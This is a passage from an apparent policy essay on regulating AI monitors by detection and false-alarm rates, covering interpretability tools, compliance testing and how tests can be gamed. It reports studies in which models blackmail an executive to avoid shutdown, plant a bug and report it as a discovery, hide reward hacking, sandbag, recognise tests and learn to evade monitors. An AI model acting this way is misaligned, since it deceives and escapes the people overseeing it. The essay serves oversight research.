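| B | 99% | 5% | 0.94 | 99 | 1 | about 500,000 |
| C | 80% | 0.001% | 0.80 | 80 | 20 | about 100 |

A and B get the same score, although B raises five times as many false alarms. C would fail a pass mark of 0.9, but it may be the only one whose alarms a small security team could check. But if a single missed action could be catastrophic, C's 20 misses would be unacceptable, and the company might prefer to pay for a lot of checking.

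Guan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often instead adjust the monitor until it has a chosen false alarm rate on ordinary use, and then report how much misbehaviour it detects at that setting. Guan and colleagues left this for future work. They think their monitors would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in the tests, and say that false alarms haven't been a big obstacle in monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents. That may be true, but a regulator would need a measured rate rather than an informal impression.

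A company can also reduce false alarms by adding a second monitor to re-examine everything that A flags. If the second monitor keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99.9% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. But the combined system detects only 90% of dangerous actions, so it would fail a 95% requirement that A met by itself. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if they come from the same family of models. The required rates should therefore apply to the whole system, including any people who decide which alarms to act on.

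A rule therefore can't merge its two rates into one score, and the maximum false alarm rate should depend on how many actions the company's agents take and how many alarms the company can handle. The 1% limit in the Heron clause looked strict in a test with 10,000 honest runs, where it allowed 100 false alarms. The rule also has to specify whether the limit applies per action or per run. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would meet a 1% limit per action, but if its mistakes are unrelated, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 87% of honest runs with 200 actions each, far above a 1% limit per run.

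Detection also needs a minimum score for each kind of harm. A monitor that scores 0.95 in 12 evaluations and 0.30 in a thirteenth still averages 0.90, even if the thirteenth is the one that tests for sabotage.

Finally, the regulator has to allow for chance. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 harmless actions with no false alarms. A large company has enough ordinary activity for that. Realistic sabotage attempts are harder to obtain, and if a monitor catches 95 out of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The regulator would have to specify whether that result meets a 95% requirement, or whether the developer must run more tests until the bottom of the range is above 95%.

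## Could tools that read a model's internal activity satisfy the rule?

Interpretability tools can already reveal things that a model doesn't write down, such as signs that it has recognised a safety test. But to replace written reasoning under an outcome requirement, a tool would need measurements of how often it detects attempted sabotage and how often it raises false alarms. The leading results from 2026 measure other things. Until some tool has those measurements, a rule that doesn't specify how developers must comply will in practice make most of them keep written reasoning.

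### Probes

A linear probe is the simplest of these tools. Researchers collect activations from cases they have already labelled, for example 500 in which a model lied and 500 in which it told the truth. They then look for a pattern of weights that separates the two groups, and score each new activation *h* as

*score = w · h + b*

Here *w · h* means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which the developer can adjust to get a tolerable false alarm rate. The score takes so little computation that a developer might be able to compute it for every token.

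A probe can learn the wrong thing from its labelled examples. If all 500 lies came from prompts that told the model to play a con artist, a probe could get every training case right by recognising role-play, then miss lies the model tells when it isn't playing a role. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, adds that each probe measures only the concept its makers chose, and that it may pick up information the model holds but doesn't use. A high score on a "deception" probe could mean that the model is deceiving someone or that it is reading a spy novel. A developer who offered a probe as its monitor would therefore have to test the probe on kinds of sabotage absent from its training data.

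### Reading the words a model is ready to say

The Anthropic study introduces a tool that needs no labels, called the Jacobian lens. It gives a short list of words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. To build it, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the last layer, for the same token and every later one. They averaged the result over a thousand passages of text, which gave them one grid of numbers, *J*, for each layer. The lens then reads an activation *h* as

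*word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))*

*W* is the model's final step from activations to tokens, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The averaging shows what an activation usually makes the model more likely to say, regardless of what it is about to say in this text. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the part of the model's activity that a few such words, typically up to 25 at a time, can describe.

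In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. The lens had recovered both steps of the calculation, although the model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

The study also suggests that a monitor should look in the J-space. According to Anthropic's own summary, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts when the researchers blocked its J-space, but it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". If complicated plans have to pass through the J-space, a monitor can watch for them there, much as it now watches the chain of thought. But the researchers found that sufficiently automatic computation bypasses the J-space, and they think well-practised misbehaviour might do the same. The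 J-space also accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The researchers then tried the lens on a test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As Claude read the emails, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake" and similar words, the share of runs in which Claude wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. So the patterns behind these words affected the model's behaviour, and testers might use the same technique to see how a model acts when it doesn't recognise a test.

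It can still be hard to tell from a word list whether a model is misbehaving. "Fake" also came up when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised some search results as an attempt to manipulate it, and again when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The model misbehaved only in the last of these cases. The researchers acknowledge that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together, so a monitor can't use it to determine who is deceiving whom. A second model could probably work that out from the transcript in many cases, but it would then be relying partly on the text again.

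### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, measured as

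*share explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)*

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is a perfect copy. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries from another model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a given passage. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text even as the score improved.

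The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

The evidence most relevant to monitoring is about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. For each transcript, the researchers used the tool to describe the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of the model's response, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned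 a test in writing. No record exists of what the model believed, so they checked the tool indirectly. The share of transcripts flagged fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the activations towards the pattern for being tested.

On the blackmail test, however, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than a reader of the text would have. The fifty tokens it described, out of several thousand, seldom included the passage where the model mentioned a test, and the descriptions of neighbouring tokens left the mention out. Describing every token would take a lot of compute, because each description is about 500 tokens long. An agent's run of 100,000 tokens would need 50 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A developer could run a probe that needs little compute on everything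 and use the autoencoder to describe only the passages the probe flags, but the autoencoder would then miss anything the probe missed.

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because they had no way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

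### Audits of models with known flaws

Model organisms offer a better check because the researchers know what they trained into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had first trained it on invented documents listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

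An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. It succeeded if its report established that the model had learned of these biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents limited to talking to the model and using the autoencoder could succeed without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that labelled this a known reward-model bias. One of those earlier tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a fixed set of features. It could show a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not why the model added the chocolate.

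However, the autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they did well by searching, and the autoencoder didn't improve their results. The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had located the relevant pattern. Autoencoders trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but never the idea of reward-model bias. Someone auditing an ordinary model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

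The Jacobian lens also detected this model's hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without that objective. In a different model organism, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared on ordinary coding requests. The researchers think the lens could help screen models for flaws introduced by training.

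Screening a model differs from monitoring what it does, though. If the same word appears when a model does a sum and when it gives a dishonest answer, a developer can't use that word to decide which answer to block. In the coding case, the deception words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The words may have reflected those documents as much as any plan to cheat. The researchers also knew each flaw when they chose which words to count, whereas a regulator looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which words to choose.

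An outcome requirement sets detection and false alarm rates for individual runs, and finding a model's hidden objective in a long audit doesn't establish either rate. A regulator could still use such audits alongside the rates, for example to decide which kinds of sabotage to test.

### A model that doesn't write from left to right

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how a developer might argue that unusual reasoning is readable. The model starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes, usually 12 to 16. Each pass gives the next one a readable draft and, for each position in the block, a list of numbers that people can't read.

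*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives upper limits for the model's opaque serial depth, counted here in elementary steps of computation rather than whole layers. The result depends almost entirely on whether those numbers count as readable:

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, the ordinary model of the same size | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the numbers between passes are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
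| DiffusionGemma, if they are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The researchers had some reason to hope that the numbers at each position were readable. The numbers are a blend of the patterns for different tokens, each weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to it. When the researchers kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and flattened the differences among those, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, so it seems to need only a few tokens' worth of information at each position.

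To check whether those tokens made sense, they then ran the model on 800 prompts from real users and compared the tokens in each pass with the finished text. Even in the earliest passes, more than 85% matched or were close in meaning to a token that ended up at or near that position. Most of what passes between drafts is therefore a guess at the final wording. When the researchers instead kept the eight most likely tokens at each position, many were unrelated to the final text, especially in later passes. These were probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

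The drafts sometimes contain steps that the finished text leaves out. The researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next terms and then replaced it with "Gold". The calculation needed the 3, but it doesn't appear in the final text. In another example, they asked the model how many perfect squares lie between 400 and 800 and had it put the answer before the reasoning. The model first wrote 9, then changed it to 8 after filling in the reasoning below. A reader of the finished text might wrongly think the model had settled on the answer first and added the reasoning to justify it.

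DiffusionGemma's monitorability scores were similar to Gemma 4's even though it wrote less. But the researchers had to leave out five of the tests that change something in the prompt, because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change. There was also no misbehaviour to detect, so the results provide little evidence about sabotage.

DiffusionGemma is also a favourable case, because its design ties the numbers between passes to the patterns for words, so a simple tool could translate them. The researchers warn that models with other designs or training, or with much larger blocks, may be harder to read. They didn't run a monitor in real use, where including the drafts would make its input much longer and more expensive. Someone writing the rule could still adopt their procedure. The developer of an unusual model could be asked to strip out everything its tool can't read, show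 that the model works as well without it, and then show that a monitor can use what is left.

### The case for relying less on text

Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, argues that developers should work towards monitoring internal states because written reasoning can never be complete. A harmful computation could happen before the chain of thought begins, or during it without leaving a clear trace.

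Some researchers want to close this gap by making models put all their reasoning into words, and a few would ban recurrent designs to achieve this. Potts thinks the goal is unattainable. He also finds it inconsistent to expect rapid progress in AI while being reassured that today's models are bad at writing deceptive reasoning. Developers adopted chains of thought because they improved results, and he expects developers to choose capability over transparency if the two ever conflict.

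This is a good argument for developing internal monitors, but it doesn't show that they work. Potts himself says that the existing tools may not be enough, and that an interpretability researcher could be expected to reach his conclusion. Text has also been more informative in practice than his argument might suggest. Before OpenAI released any transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, Potts bet that the agents' reasoning would contain a detailed record of what they did. METR later read the transcripts and found that he was largely right.

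An outcome requirement suits his position better than a permanent text requirement, because developers could keep the text while it helps and get credit for any internal tool that detects what the text doesn't show.

### When the tool knows only what people know

A tool can fail even if it passes every test its makers can devise. Suppose Heron's developer trains a reporter, a model that reads Heron's activations and reports whether a piece of code contains a deliberate flaw. The developer trains it on 10,000 pieces of code that human reviewers have already judged. The reporter could get every answer right either by translating what Heron itself represents about the code or by predicting what the reviewers would say.

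Both methods give the same answers throughout training. They differ only when Heron plants a flaw too subtle for the reviewers to notice. A reporter that translates would then answer yes, while one that predicts the reviewers' answers would answer no. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the reviewers can label only the flaws they understand. Alignment researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a reporter to output the information the model holds rather than what people would believe.

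A probe trained on human judgments is fully exposed to this problem. The Jacobian lens is less exposed because it is calculated from the model itself, without human labels. Natural language autoencoders fall in between. Their initial training teaches them to write what another model would guess from the text, and only the later training rewards information from the activation. The rise in the score from below 0.4 to at least 0.6 suggests that they learn more than guesswork. Deleting true claims from the descriptions harmed the rebuilt activations more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.

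The audit of the chocolate-loving model has a related ambiguity. Some descriptions named the invented study behind the list of biases, and that study never appeared in the autoencoder's own training text. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the chocolate-loving model, so it already had some knowledge of the study and may have drawn on that as well as on the activation it was describing.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by telling the model to commit sabotage, as Hubinger proposes. They then know that a flaw is there even if no reviewer would have found it, so they can catch a reporter that only predicts what reviewers would say. They still wouldn't know whether a model that decides on sabotage by itself has the same activations as one that follows a tester's instruction.

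### Does understanding a model justify using it?

Even a tool that correctly explained a model's workings might not be a good basis for approving the model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient. People can do without one where they can check the outputs independently. Hospitals, for example, let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, based on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence. Even a well-understood system may still be used for the wrong purpose, or with nobody monitoring it or responsible for it.

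A clinical study found a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about hazards inside a model and how well the model's behaviour reflected it. A model may therefore hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. This is partly encouraging for monitor designers, because a tool that reads the information could raise an alarm even when the answer looks fine.

Konrad and colleagues write about health care, credit, employment and criminal justice, where harm usually shows up sooner or later in outcomes that people can count. Their claim that nobody needs to look inside the model is much weaker for covert sabotage, because the model would be trying to make its outputs pass the check. Their other claim still applies, and an outcome requirement already reflects it. Under the third Heron clause, the test is whether the monitoring system in use catches sabotage,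 not whether anyone understands the model. Konrad and colleagues would add that someone must keep checking after approval and be able to withdraw it.

### Does natural language come back through the monitor?

The rule doesn't require a monitor's output to be in natural language. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary sentences, but a probe that produces only a number could satisfy the rule just as well. With either tool, the model could still reason in whatever form its developer liked.

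A developer who chose an autoencoder would still face some familiar problems with text. The descriptions are incomplete, since the rebuilt activations miss 20% to 40% of the variation in the originals. Some information may also be hard to put into words. A model with a secret trigger that makes it misbehave might be unable to describe the trigger, although tools that don't rely on words could find it. Adding a probe would give some protection, as long as it didn't miss the same things as the autoencoder.

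The two halves of an autoencoder could also develop a private code, in which harmless-looking sentences carry information that no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations were only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They think much longer training would probably produce such a code, so a regulator would need to repeat the check whenever a developer retrained the tool.

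The descriptions are also weaker evidence than a chain of thought. A sentence from an autoencoder is another model's account of the agent's activity, and it may include made-up details. It can be good enough to justify stopping a run and calling in a human, but it would be a poor basis for deciding months later who was to blame. A drafter who shares O'Keefe and Winter's concern for accountability would have to require usable records separately, even if a model's monitor met both rates without any text.

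## How would compliance be tested, and how could the test be gamed?

An independent team could test compliance by getting a model to attempt sabotage during realistic work, running the developer's monitoring system on those attempts and on honest runs, and counting how many of each it flags. The procedure is the same whether the system reads text, activations or both. But the result depends on choices such as which models the team tests and how hard the team tries to bring out their ability to hide sabotage, and a developer would prefer to make those choices itself.

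### The test procedure

Suppose a regulator sends testers to check whether Heron, the hypothetical coding agent, meets the clause requiring 95% detection and at most 1% false alarms. The testers first record the versions of the model and monitor, the alarm threshold, and who responds to alarms. Their results will apply only to that combination.

Most of the test consists of hidden side tasks like those in SHADE-Arena. Redwood Research suggests using a similar setting, Linux Arena. For example, Heron might have to repair a billing program and also copy customers' passwords to an outside server without getting caught. One team tries to make the model succeed despite a monitoring system meant to catch or stop it. The testers also run the main tasks alone to measure false alarms.

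Redwood would count a model as more monitorable if monitoring makes it less able to complete the side task uncaught. A model that often fails the side task can score well on that measure even with a mediocre monitor. Suppose Heron fails 400 of its 1,000 side tasks, and the monitor's 30 misses are all among the 600 it completes. The monitor then misses 3% of all attempts but 5% of the completed ones. If a later version completed every task and the monitor stayed the same, the overall rate could rise to 5%. Testers should therefore report both rates.

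Redwood would also test monitors on misbehaviour that arose naturally in deployment. Researchers would check how fully the model's reasoning spelled out its decision and plan, and especially whether it left out any large steps. They would also check how obvious the misbehaviour was to a weaker, trusted monitor. Under a rule that allows any method, they could give that monitor activations as well as text.

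These cases are realistic, but the sample is biased because it contains only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. If the developer's monitor found all 40 known incidents, it will score 40 out of 40 on them. Testers need cases that were discovered in other ways, such as through customer complaints or conventional security tools.

Redwood's third and most laborious kind of test uses model organisms. Auditors who don't know what flaw a model has must work out what it does wrong, what motives explain the behavior, what triggers it and what training caused it. Redwood wants these model organisms to be at least as hard to audit as current production models.

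The way researchers implant a flaw can greatly affect the result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by giving each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, to four models trained in different ways. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with its best tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations.

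Interpretability tools showed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of document-trained models, but it stayed at about 34% on models trained on conversations. A developer that supplied only document-trained models could therefore make its tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced useful evidence did not always help the investigator, which sometimes ignored the evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Testers therefore have to assess the tools and the investigator together.

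### How hard should the testers try?

Redwood describes four levels of elicitation. Heron's results might look like this, where the 970 is the figure from the original example and the others are equally hypothetical:

| Level | What the testers do | Flagged, out of 1,000 | At a 95% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Tell the model to do the side task without a monitor catching it | 995 | Pass |
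| Optimised prompt | Search for the instructions that work best | 985 | Pass |
| Some training | Train the model to do side tasks covertly | 970 | Pass |
| Heavy training | Continue that training for much longer | 800 | Fail |

If a rule required "good elicitation" without naming a level, the developer and regulator could each defend a different result. Redwood thinks testers need to do at least some training on the model, in case it is deliberately underperforming. Redwood also thinks heavy training could be worth studying but may not be necessary.

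Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, gives a reason to test models with every kind of prompt. A widely used model will probably come across text about evading monitors, including research papers, so if any prompt can make it evade the monitor, developers should assume it has that ability.

It is harder to set a limit on training. Schulz reports that in earlier experiments, enough reinforcement learning against a monitor let models evade it completely. If testers could train without limit, perhaps no model would pass. The relevant comparison is between the training needed for evasion and the pressure the model experienced in normal development, which is also the standard Hubinger would eventually prefer. Schulz considers making this comparison rigorous an open problem. Until someone solves it, a regulator would have to choose a partly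 arbitrary limit, such as a fixed share of the computation used in the model's post-training.

### Who runs the test?

Testers need to be able to train the model, see its activations and inspect the monitoring system in use. Companies have begun to offer outsiders more of this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but said they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

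Evaluators' right to publish their findings is still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports. A statute could avoid part of this dispute by requiring companies to disclose the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the level of elicitation in every case, while letting them redact details of their designs.

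Someone also has to choose and pay the testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of companies paying their own auditors, along with alternatives. If developers could pick their own testers, firms known for gentle elicitation would attract business. The regulator could instead assign testers from an approved list and charge developers for the cost.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the example supports it. Redwood's six-monthly reviews would also cover models still in development. Under an outcome requirement, the first test should come before the model gets access to the company's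 own systems, with another after any major change to the model or monitor.

### Schulz's two-part safety case

A test produces numbers, and a developer still has to argue that those numbers make the model safe to use. Schulz proposes an argument in two parts:

1. The model can't cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work towards a catastrophe, a monitor will detect it.

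To test a model that might copy itself out of its developer's systems, testers would first stop it from writing any reasoning and check that it can no longer escape. They would then let it write its reasoning and check that the monitor catches its attempts. The chain of thought can be incomplete or unfaithful. The model may reason silently about harmless things and write irrelevant remarks, as long as it can't work out how to escape without the monitor noticing.

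If the monitor reads only text, both parts contribute to the share of attempts it misses:

*missed = s + (1 − s) × m*

Here *s* is the share of attempts that succeed without written reasoning, and *m* is the share of the rest that the monitor misses. If *s* is 2% and *m* is 3%, the total undetected share is about 4.9%, just within a 5% limit. If *s* rises to 6%, the total exceeds the limit even if the text monitor misses nothing. As models get better at silent reasoning, developers will find it harder to keep *s* low.

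Testers can get *s* wrong in either direction. If they block the chain of thought but let the model write a long answer, it may reason in the answer, and they will overestimate what it can do without writing. They will underestimate this ability if they don't get the model's best performance. For example, some models do better when they can produce meaningless filler, because the extra tokens allow more computation, so a test that doesn't allow filler can miss what they can do.

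The argument can apply to any kind of monitoring if "chain of thought" is replaced with "whatever the monitoring system can read". The first part is then that the model can't cause a catastrophe using only computation the system can't read, and the second part is that the system detects attempts that use computation it can read.

The first claim is harder to test without text, because testers can take away a model's written reasoning, but the model can't run without its activations. They could block only the patterns that the tool reads, much as Anthropic's researchers did with the J-space, and see whether the model can still carry out sabotage. If it can, it may be doing dangerous planning where the tool can't detect it. If it can't, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because blocking the patterns may have damaged the model's abilities in general.

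Schulz suggests another approach, using a separate model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Developers could run it only in risky situations, and because they would train it separately, it would face less pressure to hide anything. Schulz leaves open how to show that its translations are accurate and not just plausible. If a developer can't establish the first part, it would have to rely on the detection rate alone, so the level of elicitation would matter even more.

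### Narrow definitions of danger

The developer's easiest way to pass is to define danger as something its monitor already catches. If the only forbidden act were copying model weights, Heron could plant flaws in the company's software and still comply. A drafter could take the choice away from the developer:

> The regulator sets the list of forbidden acts and adds any act that has caused a serious incident at any developer. Each test includes some acts that the developer has not seen in advance.

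Developers would lose some certainty about passing, because a monitor built for the published list could fail on the unpublished acts. The regulator would have to keep inventing realistic situations, and could use each only a few times before developers learned what it contained. A catch-all ban on "anything the user would not want" would avoid the need for a list, but testers would disagree about which runs broke it. Even with the unpublished acts, the tests would cover only kinds of harm that someone had thought of.

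### Monitors tuned to the test

A developer could run a slow, expensive monitor during the test and a cheaper one afterwards, or train its monitor on examples that closely resemble the test. The third Heron clause already rules out the first of these, which resembles what Volkswagen did, but a regulator would have to check. The rule could add:

The monitoring system must have the same settings and staff in the test as in daily use. The regulator may stage further attempts during daily use without notice.

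Testers could compare the monitor's alarm rate on the honest test runs with its rate in the company's logs. If it flags 1% of honest runs in the test but only 0.01% of similar work in ordinary use, someone has probably changed the threshold. The surprise attempts would also show whether staff respond when they aren't expecting a test.

The drawback is that developers could no longer freely improve their monitors, since a company that updates its monitor every week can't repeat a full test each time. The regulator could allow small updates after a shorter test on tasks the company hasn't seen. Staging real attempts is also risky, because a sabotage attempt that nobody catches could damage a working system. Testers would have to use harmless stand-ins, such as fake passwords.

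### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A lenient test makes a developer look better than it should, even if nobody intends it to. The model may also be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, tested whether auditors could detect this. One group made five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. When they could also train the models, they still got only two right.

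The results are more encouraging for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest ones too, which is why it was an unreliable way to tell them apart. But a regulator may not need to tell them apart, since it needs only the model's best attempt. The rule could say:

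Testers must train the model to commit the forbidden acts covertly, up to the regulator's limit on training. The developer's score is the lowest detection rate the testers find at any level of effort.

It is unclear whether the single-answer method would work for sabotage. Taylor and colleagues used questions with known answers and built the underperformance into their models, which may have made it easier to remove. For sabotage, testers would need an example of an attempt that gets past the monitor, and they may not have one. Schulz adds that a model might resist the training by never trying the actions that would earn a reward.

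The clause also requires testers to create a model that is unusually good at covert sabotage. They would have to secure it like any other dangerous model and delete it afterwards. The lowest score at any level will usually come from the most training, so the limit on training would largely determine who passes.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model outscored its other models.

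Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise tests when asked, which doesn't show that models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. But there are signs that recognition affects safety results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, their covert behaviour decreased but their awareness of their situation increased, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test.

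Recognition matters less when testers have instructed or trained a model to commit sabotage, because they aren't waiting to see whether it misbehaves. It could still distort the result if the model deliberately hid badly. It matters much more in tests of what a model does by choice. A drafter might write:

Testers must report how well the model can tell test runs from ordinary use. If they can suppress this ability, they must repeat the test with it suppressed.

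Reporting scores seems better than setting a maximum. Every model in the study would have exceeded a limit of 0.6, for example, and developers might respond to a limit by training models not to mention that they recognise a test. To measure recognition, testers need records of real use, which raises privacy problems. These records should also come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript seemed depended partly on which model wrote it.

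Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested has uncertain effects too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that awareness of tests takes several forms with different effects on behaviour, so reducing the total amount of awareness is not a reliable target. A model that thinks a test is measuring its abilities may behave differently from one that thinks the test is checking its honesty. Testers would have to compare the model's behaviour with and without suppression instead of assuming that its behaviour under suppression is its true behaviour.

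### Prototypes outside the scope

If the rule covers only products, a developer can keep a hard-to-monitor model in its laboratory and use it to write the company's software. Redwood's definition of a near-frontier model already covers prototypes, and a drafter could combine it with an earlier starting point:

> The duty applies from the first time a near-frontier model can act on the developer's own systems, whether or not the developer intends to release the model.

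A company may try many variants of a design, and fully testing each one would be impractical and could slow research considerably. Redwood's reporting scheme would have companies report the opaque serial depth of their most widely used internal models and of the deepest model in significant use. A regulator could fully test those models and sample the rest. A developer might then avoid full testing by spreading its work across many lightly used variants, so the regulator would have to count closely related models together.

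### Agents that share internal states

Two agents might each pass a test alone and still hide a plan when they work together. Suppose one copy of Heron finds a weakness in a program and another has permission to exploit it. A monitor that reads only text can read any text messages they exchange, but not activations that the first copy passes directly to the second.

Redwood's proposed reports on such communication would include whether agents store shared memories in this form and whether one agent receives parts of another's "KV cache", which holds what a model has computed about earlier tokens. Measuring opaque serial depth for the whole group would help, but Redwood warns that some kinds of cache sharing could allow worrying communication while adding little depth. The rule could instead say:

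> Where agents exchange information, the duty applies to the group, and the monitoring system must have access to every channel between them.

Groups of agents are hard to test thoroughly. The 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident could have formed about 719,000 pairs, so testers could try only a small sample of the possible combinations. The agents' messages were readable, and METR drew much of its account from them. If the agents had exchanged activations instead, investigators would have needed a tool to interpret them, and those messages may not look like the activations the tool was built to read.

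### Text trained to look right

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative, whether or not the developer intends it. In the post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) offer a way to predict when this will happen. They separate rewards for the reasoning text from rewards for the final output and ask whether the same text can both earn a high reward and accurately describe the computation behind the output.

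A reward for reasoning in capital letters doesn't conflict with a reward for completing the task, because the model can still write its plan in capitals. Rewards do conflict when one penalises any mention of cheating and the other favours results that only cheating can achieve, since no honest account of the computation can score well on both. In two experimental settings, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under rewards that didn't conflict. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no harm.

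Developers could use this framework to check a reward before a large training run, but it doesn't seem to cover training that rewards only outputs. Schulz describes a 2025 research note by Luke Marks, Jacob Drori and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its output can also make it mention cheating less in its reasoning, while it continues to cheat. They call this feedback spillover. They attribute it partly to the same weights producing both texts and partly to a correlation between the texts' contents, so reducing something in the output tends to reduce it in the reasoning too.

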